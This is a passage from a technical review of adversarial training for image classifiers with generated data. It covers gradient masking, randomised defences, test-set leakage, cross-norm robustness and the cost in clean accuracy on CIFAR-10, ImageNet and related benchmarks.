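Repeated runs can also reveal that a method sometimes fails completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies a fast form of adversarial training that collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 succeeded, averaging 50.45 ± 0.20%. Even if the safeguard did nothing, all four would succeed about one time in sixteen, so a few more runs would make the evidence much stronger.

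### How a penalty can hide gradients

A sensitivity penalty can encourage gradient masking, the problem of obfuscated gradients that undermined many GAN defences. Training usually estimates the penalty with a gradient-based attack, so the network can lower the estimate either by becoming stable or by making that attack fail.

The earlier logistic classifier, with weights 2 and −1, gives one input a logit of z = 1. If we multiply the weights and the constant by 100, every prediction stays the same because z keeps its sign. But the logit for this input is now 100, and a computer rounds p, the probability of class 1, to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, so it becomes zero and PGD can't move from the original input.

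With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker can lower the original classifier's logit from 1 to −0.2 and the rescaled classifier's from 100 to −20, so the same perturbation fools both. The KL divergence at that point is about 20 for the rescaled classifier, but a gradient search starting near the original input never reaches that point, so the penalty computed during training is almost zero. Meanwhile, the classification loss on unaltered inputs rewards larger logits.

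The loss in AutoAttack's targeted APGD avoids this problem by using a ratio:

$$-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, z_t is that of the target class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. If the four largest logits are 10, 8, 4 and 2, with the true class first and the target class second, the loss is −2/7. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the loss.

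Croce and Hein's results show masking in practice. The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' model with that of models by Atzmon and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the first model and 0.031 for the others.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
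| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack hardly affects the second model, because the gradients of the loss are almost all zero. Dividing the model's logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

Several signs point to masking:

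- **An attack without gradients does better than attacks with them.** Square Attack should normally be the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it was the strongest against the model of Xiao and colleagues. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard, ran it with 30 restarts and reduced that model's accuracy further, to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.
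- **A stronger attack causes a large drop.** *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses this sign, and notes that training with one-step attacks at 8/255 is very unstable and sometimes ends in masking.
- **Accuracy stays high as the budget grows.** With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so accuracy has to collapse. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) checks that it falls to zero, and that the loss under a one-step attack rises steadily with the budget.

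Where Gowal and colleagues applied these checks, their models passed. For the best model, robust accuracy was 68.46% after the first attack, 66.13% after the second and 66.11% after the third. Square Attack did not lower it further. The loss also changed smoothly around the two test images they plotted.

Passing a few checks still doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that seem unlikely to mask gradients because every component is differentiable. They kept 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD, but other attacks could break them completely.

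### Defences that rely on randomness

Some defences add random noise or transformations at test time, so the gradient changes from one pass to the next. An attack that follows the gradient from a single pass may then not move in a consistent direction. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many passes, which is called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein averaged 20 passes when they tested nine randomised models. They found lower robust accuracy than reported for all nine, and the difference was more than ten points for seven. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%, but they measured 26.3%.

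Randomness also gives an attacker more chances. If an altered image fools the classifier on 10% of passes and the passes are independent, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for robustness.

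RobustBench excludes classifiers that have random components, have gradients that are generally zero, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make standard attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. When a classifier has random components, averaging gradients isn't always enough to attack it effectively, and the definition of robust accuracy changes because the same image can get different predictions.

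These rules don't affect classifiers that use a diffusion model only during training, but they exclude methods that use one to clean images with random noise at test time. Huang and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of one classifier built on noisy diffusion features dropped substantially once the attack averaged over the noise.

### Leaks from the test set

If the generator copies test images, the test result is misleading, because the classifier has trained on images that are supposed to be new to it. Copies of training images don't cause this problem, though they add little variety.

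The nearest-neighbour test of Gowal and colleagues can detect copying of training images, though the result depends on the features used. With Inception features, DDPM samples were closest to a training image as often as to a test image. With features from LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, 31.2% were closest to a training image and 26.4% to a test image. Chance would almost never produce such a gap with 10,000 samples, so the DDPM's samples probably resemble its training images slightly more than the test images.

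This test can miss a leak of test images. If the generator trained on both the training and test sets, its samples may be equally close to both, but the same can happen with a generator that never saw the test images. A better test compares how close the samples are to the test set and to similar photographs that the generator can't have used. One candidate is CIFAR-10.1, a set of CIFAR-10-style images collected later. Because its images differ slightly from the originals, a person should also look at the closest pairs.

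Three further checks are cheap:

- **Trace the training data.** List what the generator, the labeller and any other pretrained network learned from. A generator trained on all of ImageNet, for example, may have seen TinyImageNet's test images. Gowal and colleagues gained 5.10 points on TinyImageNet with such a generator, and this result deserves the check.
- **Split the test set.** Compare the gain on test images that have a very similar generated image with the gain on the rest. A much larger gain on the first group suggests a leak.
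- **Remove near copies and retrain.** If the gain disappears, it came from those copies.

### Attacks the classifier was not trained against

Most of these classifiers are trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Robustness to one kind of attack therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

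Huang and colleagues list results for both. The models in the table trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, without feature alignment.

| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
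| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.00% |

Much of the gain under ℓ∞ attacks, which were used in training, carries over to ℓ2 attacks. Going from one million to 20 million images, with longer training, added 3.96 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 3.55 under ℓ2 attacks. The larger WRN-70-16 then gained another 3.38 points under ℓ∞ attacks but lost 0.47 under ℓ2 attacks, so it may have specialised in the attack used in training. Size alone can't explain the drop under ℓ2 attacks, because the vision transformer improved under both.

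Training directly against ℓ2 attacks works much better. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 this way with only a million DDPM samples, and it reached 77.37% at nearly the same ℓ2 budget.

Robustness gained against one type of attack may also fail to transfer to another. On ImageNet, adding generated images raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 under ℓ∞ attacks from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowered its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 2 from 53.26% to 50.75%. A convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, improved under both attacks.

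*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across ten models when it considers several norms together. The figure is rough because the paper's list of models contains errors, including the wrong network for a result by Rebuffi and colleagues. Still, accuracy under a single norm can greatly overstate how well a model resists an attacker who can choose among several norms.

Croce and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern for changes that aren't designed as attacks. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, on photographs from another source and on corrupted images. This correlation spans many kinds of robust model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of generated data.

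Average accuracy can also hide weak classes. Croce and colleagues found that the "deer" class loses an unusually large amount of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, though not under ℓ2 attacks. More robust models generally had smaller relative differences between classes, but some training methods increased these differences. Finding out whether generated images help every class therefore requires comparing each class separately. With 1,000 test images per class, each class accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a difference of one or two points could be sampling noise.

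### The record on CIFAR-10

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 is 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved it by modifying a trained classifier, the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which had reached 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust of 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for this task, all published between 2018 and 2024. The best model of Huang and colleagues, also from 2026, reaches 72.03%.

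MeanSparse computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel over the training set. When a feature value is within a set number of standard deviations of its channel's mean, the network replaces it with the mean. Small changes within that range then have no effect on later layers. Clean accuracy stays almost the same.

The replacement also blocks gradients for values in that range. Amini and colleagues add it after training partly because it would interfere with learning, and it can interfere with a gradient-based attack in the same way. An adaptive attack can get around this by computing gradients as if the replacement left every value unchanged. Ordinary adversarial training with generated data accounts for 73.71 points of the record, and only the last 1.57 depend on this step.

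### Is 100% possible?

The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues predict a limit of about 90%. Reaching it with current methods would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly a billion times the compute used for their best model. Because this is such a large extrapolation, they also looked for direct evidence of a limit.

The researchers took the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unaltered versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 no longer showed their original class; a horse, for example, might now look like a different animal. In 39% of the invalid images, most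 of the people chose the same incorrect class as the model.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they had also been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the scaling laws predict.

This agreement is suggestive, but the study has clear limits:

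- **Few raters.** Three people took part, and all of them belonged to the research team.
- **Untested images.** Nobody rated the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The 90.46% assumes perfect human accuracy on them.
- **Hard originals.** The people's accuracy on the unaltered versions was below 90% too, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack.
- **One target.** The attack was aimed at one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily, so the share of invalid images could rise as classifiers improve.

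Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. This somewhat favors the network, because the study removed only images that the network had got wrong. If 300 of the images it got right were also invalid, removing them would lower the figure only to 78.8%.

RobustBench is based on the assumption that a perturbation within the budget never changes an image's true class. The study suggests that this is false for about 7% of the test set at 8/255, so a classifier with a perfect score would be giving the original labels to images that no longer show those classes. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the benchmark and designing attacks that keep the class recognisable. Their preliminary results indicate that attacks during training also make some images lose their original class. In those cases, the sensitivity penalty teaches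 the classifier to ignore a real change of class.

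## Measuring the cost in clean accuracy and reducing it

How much clean accuracy robust training loses depends on the baseline. The WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained with 20 million generated images classifies 92.44% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. That is 7.8 points above the 84.62% that Huang and colleagues report for a slightly larger network trained robustly without generated images. But it is about 3.6 points below the roughly 96% that a WRN-28-10 reaches with standard training, and 7.1 points below the 99.50% reached by the best standard model of any design.

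### Compared with robust training on real images alone

Adding generated data to robust training usually raises clean accuracy. The table gives results from Gowal and colleagues with and without DDPM samples.

| Dataset, budget and network | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WRN-70-16, 1 million samples | 85.29% → 86.94% | 57.14% → 63.58% |
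| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WRN-70-16, 100 million samples | 85.29% → 88.74% | 57.14% → 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WRN-70-16 | 90.90% → 90.83% | 74.50% → 78.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, WRN-70-16 | 60.86% → 60.46% | 30.03% → 33.49% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, WRN-28-10 | 92.87% → 94.15% | 56.83% → 60.90% |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞, WRN-28-10 | 51.56% → 60.95% | 21.56% → 26.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ResNet-152 | 68.74% → 68.78% | 44.44% → 45.30% |

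Clean accuracy fell in two rows of the table, by seven test images in the ℓ2 row and by forty in the CIFAR-100 row. Both drops could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, wrong pseudo-labels may also have contributed, since the labeller was only about 80% accurate. Newer generated samples seem to have solved the problem. Huang and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 68.34% for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million EDM images, nearly eight points higher than the much larger network in the table.

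The largest gain was on TinyImageNet, but the generator had been trained on all of ImageNet, so images from outside TinyImageNet probably account for much of it. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found clearer gains than Gowal and colleagues did. With four million images from a newer diffusion model, clean accuracy rose from 71.91% to 74.40% for a ConvNeXt-B and from 73.75% to 74.67% for a ViT-B/16.

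### Compared with standard training

A drop in clean accuracy from 96.00% to 92.44% nearly doubles the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images, from 400 to 756. The size of the drop depends on which standard model is the baseline. Gowal and colleagues' labeller, also a WRN-28-10, reached 95.68%, and other published figures are nearer 95.2%, so the drop is between about 2.8 and 3.6 points.

The loss of clean accuracy was much larger without generated data. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which introduced TRADES, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) got 95.29% clean accuracy from a WRN-34-10 with standard training and 84.92% with TRADES. Generated data, longer training and other improvements have together removed about two thirds of that 10.4-point gap.

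Bunzel's VanillaBench benchmark, from July 2026, makes this kind of comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. It subtracts a standard model's accuracy from each robust model's clean accuracy. One reference is a standard model of the same architecture, whose accuracy comes from public model collections or the paper that introduced it. Others come from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results: the best accuracy, the median, the median of the top ten, and the best as of the robust model's year.

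| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, same architecture | Mean gap, exact matches only | Mean gap, best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 | −17.88 |

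The mean gap in clean accuracy to a standard model of the same architecture ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but many of the matches are approximate. Bunzel found a reference for 184 models, and for 94 of them the reference is a related architecture because no standard accuracy was available for the exact one. On CIFAR-10, these approximate matches probably understate the loss for large networks. The reference for a WRN-70-16 is a WRN-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy, but even a WRN-28-10, which is smaller than the WRN-70-16, reaches 96.00%.

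On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches seem to overstate the loss of clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the reference apparently comes from the wrong dataset. The gap would be 5.6 points if measured against the 80.75% that Bunzel lists for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The exact matches are more trustworthy and give mean gaps of 4.0 to 14.0 points, but only ten CIFAR-100 models have an exact match.

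VanillaBench also doesn't separate models trained with generated data from the rest, so its averages describe robust training in general. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks, several of which used generated data, average 93.65% clean accuracy, six points above the mean for all 98 models.

The gap to the best standard model is not due to robustness alone, since the best models are often larger and are trained on more data. Bunzel tries to exclude models with extra training data, but the best reference models stay the same. On ImageNet, the best is still CoCa, which was trained on large outside collections of images and text. Some figure captions in the paper also contradict its tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, far below the mean in the table.

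### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which clean and robust accuracy conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that knows the stripes is always right on unaltered inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy. Here the attack changes the correct class along with the input, so the classifier should not be required to keep its prediction the same.

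*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a conflict between accuracy and robustness in a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input value equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d values is noisy, with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the noisy values' average matches the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every input value by 0.06 toward −y reverses the mean of the noisy values, and accuracy falls below 1%. The shift is too small to change the sign of the first value, so a classifier that uses only that sign is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

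Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do well on both measures. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

A classifier's robust accuracy can be at most 19 times its clean error rate, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The attacker can make the noisy values look as if they came from the opposite class. An attacked input with a correct first value then looks like an unaltered input from the opposite class with an incorrect first value, and the classifier has to get one of them wrong. The factor is 19 because correct first values are 19 times as common as incorrect ones.

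More data can't resolve either conflict. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute the cost instead to having too few examples. They study linear regression without noise, where the true model is both accurate and robust, and show that extra training points can still make the learned model worse.

Their example has three input values. Suppose the true weights of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example has zeros in those two places, so it gives no information about their weights, and a learner that prefers small weights sets both to 0. Now add a correctly labelled example in which both values are 1. It shows that the two weights add up to 1, and the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. If the second value varies much more than the first, the new mistake in its weight does a lot of damage.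 With variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared errors are:

| Training | First two weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 0 and 0 | 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1 |
| Correct extra example added | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75 |
| Unlabeled inputs used as well | 0.91 and 0.09 | 1 × 0.09² + 10 × 0.09² ≈ 0.09 |

The last row applies the idea behind robust self-training. Among all weights that fit the examples, the learner picks those whose predictions on unlabeled inputs stay closest to the standard model's. The second value varies a lot across the unlabeled inputs, so the learner keeps that value's weight near 0 and changes the first weight instead.

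Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in this linear setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model, and its robust error equals its clean error. Clean error doesn't rise because the true weights satisfy every constraint that the learner imposes, so moving the standard model to the nearest point that satisfies those constraints can't take it further from them, provided that distance is measured by the effect on predictions. The proof assumes labels without noise, attacks that never change the right answer, and unlimited unlabeled inputs from the true distribution, which a generator can supply only approximately.

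*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows a similar effect with a staircase function. A straight line through a few labelled points predicts well, but a curve forced to be flat around each of those points can have large errors between them. Robust self-training mostly removes the problem, because the straight line can label more points for fitting the curve.

### Which explanation fits the results?

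The explanations differ on whether unlimited data would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. In Raghunathan and colleagues' account it would, but if Tsipras and colleagues' example describes real images, part of the loss would remain.

Their experiments also seem to conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but reduced it as the set grew. Both trends may be parts of one curve. Min and colleagues, whom Raghunathan and colleagues cite, prove for a simple model that under weak attacks the gap first widens and then closes as the amount of data increases. The gap never closes when attacks are strong enough to change the true answer.

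Another disagreement is about what human performance shows. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that because people are accurate and unaffected by tiny perturbations, a classifier with both properties must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. A robust network would have to give up those patterns and the accuracy they provide.

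Adding unlabeled images is a more direct test. Raghunathan and colleagues used the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had collected and measured robustness with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
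| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

For both methods, the unlabeled images removed about half of the loss in clean accuracy relative to standard training. The remaining loss is slightly larger when measured against standard self-training, which used the same images. At small perturbation budgets, robust self-training had better clean accuracy than standard training at every labeled set size. The improvement over adversarial training was about three times as large with little labeled data as with a lot.

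The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, training on the worst of ten random changes raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. A slightly rotated photograph of a ship still shows a ship, so robustness to these changes doesn't conflict with clean accuracy.

These results suggest that most of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from having too little data. The best robust classifiers trained with generated images support this view, now reaching 93% to 95% clean accuracy, although they also differ in network and training. Part of the remaining loss could be unavoidable at 8/255. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 7% of test images no longer showed their original class after an attack, much as in the striped example. This evidence is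 indirect, because an altered horse that looks like a deer forces a classifier to misclassify an unaltered image only if a real photograph of a deer lies close enough to it.

### Ways to reduce the cost

**Lowering β.** Zhang and colleagues varied β, the weight on the sensitivity penalty in the TRADES loss, when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without generated data. The last column is calculated from their results.

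| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 steps of PGD) | Robust points lost per clean point gained, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | – |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 4.4 |

Lowering β at first recovers clean accuracy with little loss of robust accuracy, but further gains come with steadily larger losses. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy changed by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β. For a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, lowering β from 6 to 1 raised clean accuracy by 3.7 points and reduced robust accuracy by 7.5. With generated data, Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy hardly changed for β between 3 and 8, so a value near 3 is a sensible starting point.

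**Changing the robustness penalty.** *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to the usual definition of robust error. Suppose an image has a 60% probability of being a cat, and a small alteration lowers the true probability to 40%. Ordinary robust training uses 60% as the target for both images. It therefore penalises a classifier for predicting the correct probability for the altered image, which pushes it towards predictions that are too smooth.

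Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares each prediction with the true probabilities at the altered input:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'}D\big(p_{\text{true}}(x'),\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

The usual error has p_true(x) in place of p_true(x′). The true probabilities minimise SCORE, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict by definition. Nobody knows them for real images, but if D is a proper distance, the triangle inequality gives

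$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{usual}}+C,$$

where C measures how much the true probabilities themselves change within the perturbation budget. Reducing the usual error therefore helps until it reaches C. Below C, the classifier becomes too smooth and SCORE starts to rise again. In a one-dimensional example, this happened at about 0.12, and Pang and colleagues suggest it as a possible explanation of robust overfitting.

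The KL divergence is not a proper distance, so the squared difference between the two lists of probabilities replaces it. The squared difference can't exceed 2, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. If an attack lowers the probability of a class from 99% to 1% in a two-class problem, the KL divergence is 4.5 and the squared difference is 1.9. A few very unstable images therefore have less influence on training.

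Pang and colleagues report top results on RobustBench using a million DDPM samples. But their training still compares altered inputs with the original label, so it only approximates the new definition. C is unknown in practice, so there is no direct way to tell when the classifier has become too smooth.

Other changes to the loss give mixed results. With 20 million generated images, the improved KL loss raised robust accuracy by 0.44 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.28, while feature alignment raised both. Huang and colleagues also list ADR, a method that softens the training labels. It raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 86.11% without generated images and left robust accuracy unchanged, but it reportedly lowers clean accuracy when generated images are used.

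MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, combines the outputs of a robust and a standard classifier without further training. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.23%, the highest among the 98 ℓ∞-robust models and, according to Bunzel, 4.27 points below the best standard model.

For example, a plain weighted average might give the robust classifier a weight of 0.8 and the standard one 0.2. In the worst case, an attack makes the standard classifier completely certain of a wrong class. The average is still right if the robust classifier gives the correct class a probability more than 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points, higher than that of the wrong class. On an unaltered image, the standard classifier can correct a robust one that is wrong by less than 25 points. The average loses robustness on images where the robust classifier is only narrowly right. MixedNUTS transforms the outputs before mixing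 them, to balance clean accuracy and robustness better than a plain average does. Every prediction needs both networks, and a fair test has to attack the two together.

**Using more or better samples** takes more computing time but doesn't sacrifice robustness. When Gowal and colleagues went from one million to 100 million DDPM samples and trained for longer, their largest network gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of robust accuracy. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and their model trained only on generated images reached 93.27% clean accuracy. Progress is slow near the top, though. The WRN-28-10, with 92.44% clean accuracy, is only 1.2 points behind the best model and took at most about a thirtieth of the computation.

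### Deciding whether the trade is worth making

Robust training pays off if it prevents more harm on attacked inputs than it causes on ordinary ones. Let Δ_clean be the clean accuracy lost, Δ_robust the robust accuracy gained, and k the harm from a successful attack relative to an ordinary mistake. The two sides balance when the share of attacked inputs is

$$q^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}+k\,\Delta_{\text{robust}}}.$$

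The table sets k = 1 and treats the robust accuracy of standard models as zero.

| Choice | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images, instead of standard training | 3.56 | 67.31 | 5% |
| TRADES without generated images, instead of standard training | 10.37 | 53.08 | 16% |
| TRADES with β = 6 instead of β = 1, without generated images | 3.72 | 7.47 | 33% |
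| Improved KL loss instead of the ordinary one, with 20 million generated images | 0.28 | 0.44 | 39% |

With generated data, robust training becomes worthwhile at about a third of the attack rate that TRADES needed without it. The lower rows show that the last few points of robustness are hard to justify unless attacks are very common or very harmful. If a successful attack does ten times the harm of an ordinary mistake, β = 6 is better than β = 1 once about 5% of inputs are attacks.

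Suppose a filter checks a million images a day, and a thousand of them are attacks. Replacing the standard WRN-28-10 with the robust one would cause about 35,600 more ordinary mistakes a day and stop about 670 attacks. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than about 53 ordinary mistakes, which might be true for a filter for illegal material but would not be for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

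The calculation assumes attackers who know the network's weights and use the full budget of 8/255. Weaker attackers change the figures. Huang and colleagues report that the same robust WRN-28-10 still classifies 88.38% of images correctly under attacks of 2/255. If stronger attacks are unlikely, training with a smaller attack budget should also preserve more clean accuracy.

Attackers who can try more than once are harder to stop. A robust accuracy of 67.31% means that attacks succeed on about a third of images, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack. An attacker who can try three unrelated images therefore has about a 70% chance of succeeding on at least one. For such attackers, Δ_robust should be the reduction in their chance of succeeding at least once, which can be much smaller than the benchmark figure.

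## Using the method on larger images, certified defences, medical images and text

Most of the evidence for training with generated images comes from CIFAR-10. The procedure needs only small changes for other photographs, but certified defences need a different kind of classifier. Medical datasets are often very small, and text needs a new definition of a small perturbation.

### Other image datasets

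The table gives robust accuracies at ε = 8/255 for SVHN and TinyImageNet, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. The first five rows come from Gowal and colleagues, who used DDPM samples, and the last two from Huang and colleagues.

| Dataset and network | No generated images | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.07 |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | 26.66% | 5.10 |
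| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 100 epochs | 40.04% | 42.31% | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 200 epochs | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 49.40% | 54.34% | 4.94 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, pretrained | 51.62% | 54.88% | 3.26 |

The SVHN result is the easiest to interpret because the generator learned only from SVHN's own training images. At a budget of 0.015, Ghosh and colleagues measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 68.3% without extra data, 75.3% with SVHN's 531,000 extra photographs and 75.2% with a million DDPM samples. The generated images helped about as much as the extra photographs, although those photographs are easier than the main set and the run with generated images lasted twice as long.

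The TinyImageNet gain is less informative, since the generator had seen all of ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the ResNet-152 gained less from generated images when it trained for longer, because the baseline was still improving, by 4.4 points between 100 and 200 epochs. ImageNet also has about 1,300 real images per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, longer training increased the gain because the baseline overfitted. The ResNet-50 hardly gained on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory that a network of limited capacity depends more on the quality of the generator.

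Huang and colleagues found larger gains, averaged over three runs, but their experiments differ in almost every respect. They used newer networks and four million images from LightningDiT, a newer diffusion model. Their classifiers also started from the weights of DINOv3, a model pretrained on a large separate image collection. Both versions of each network started from the same weights, so the comparison within a row is fair, but the gains don't measure what generated images would add to a network trained on ImageNet alone.

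The pretrained weights seem to matter more than the generated images. With generated images, a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch reached 48.06% robust accuracy, 6.8 points less than the pretrained one. Huang and colleagues give no from-scratch result without generated images, so it is unknown how much the images help without pretraining.

Larger images require some changes to the recipe:

- **A cheaper attack.** Huang and colleagues used three PGD steps during ImageNet training instead of ten. An epoch still took about 20 minutes on four H100 GPUs, compared with two minutes on CIFAR, so 100 epochs took about 33 hours.
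- **More real images in each batch.** Gowal and colleagues used 80% real images on ImageNet. The real images are more plentiful there, and good samples are harder to generate at high resolution.
- **Many more samples, if the ratio is to match CIFAR-10.** Four million generated images are only about three times ImageNet's real training set. A million are twenty times CIFAR-10's, and the same ratio on ImageNet would take about 26 million.

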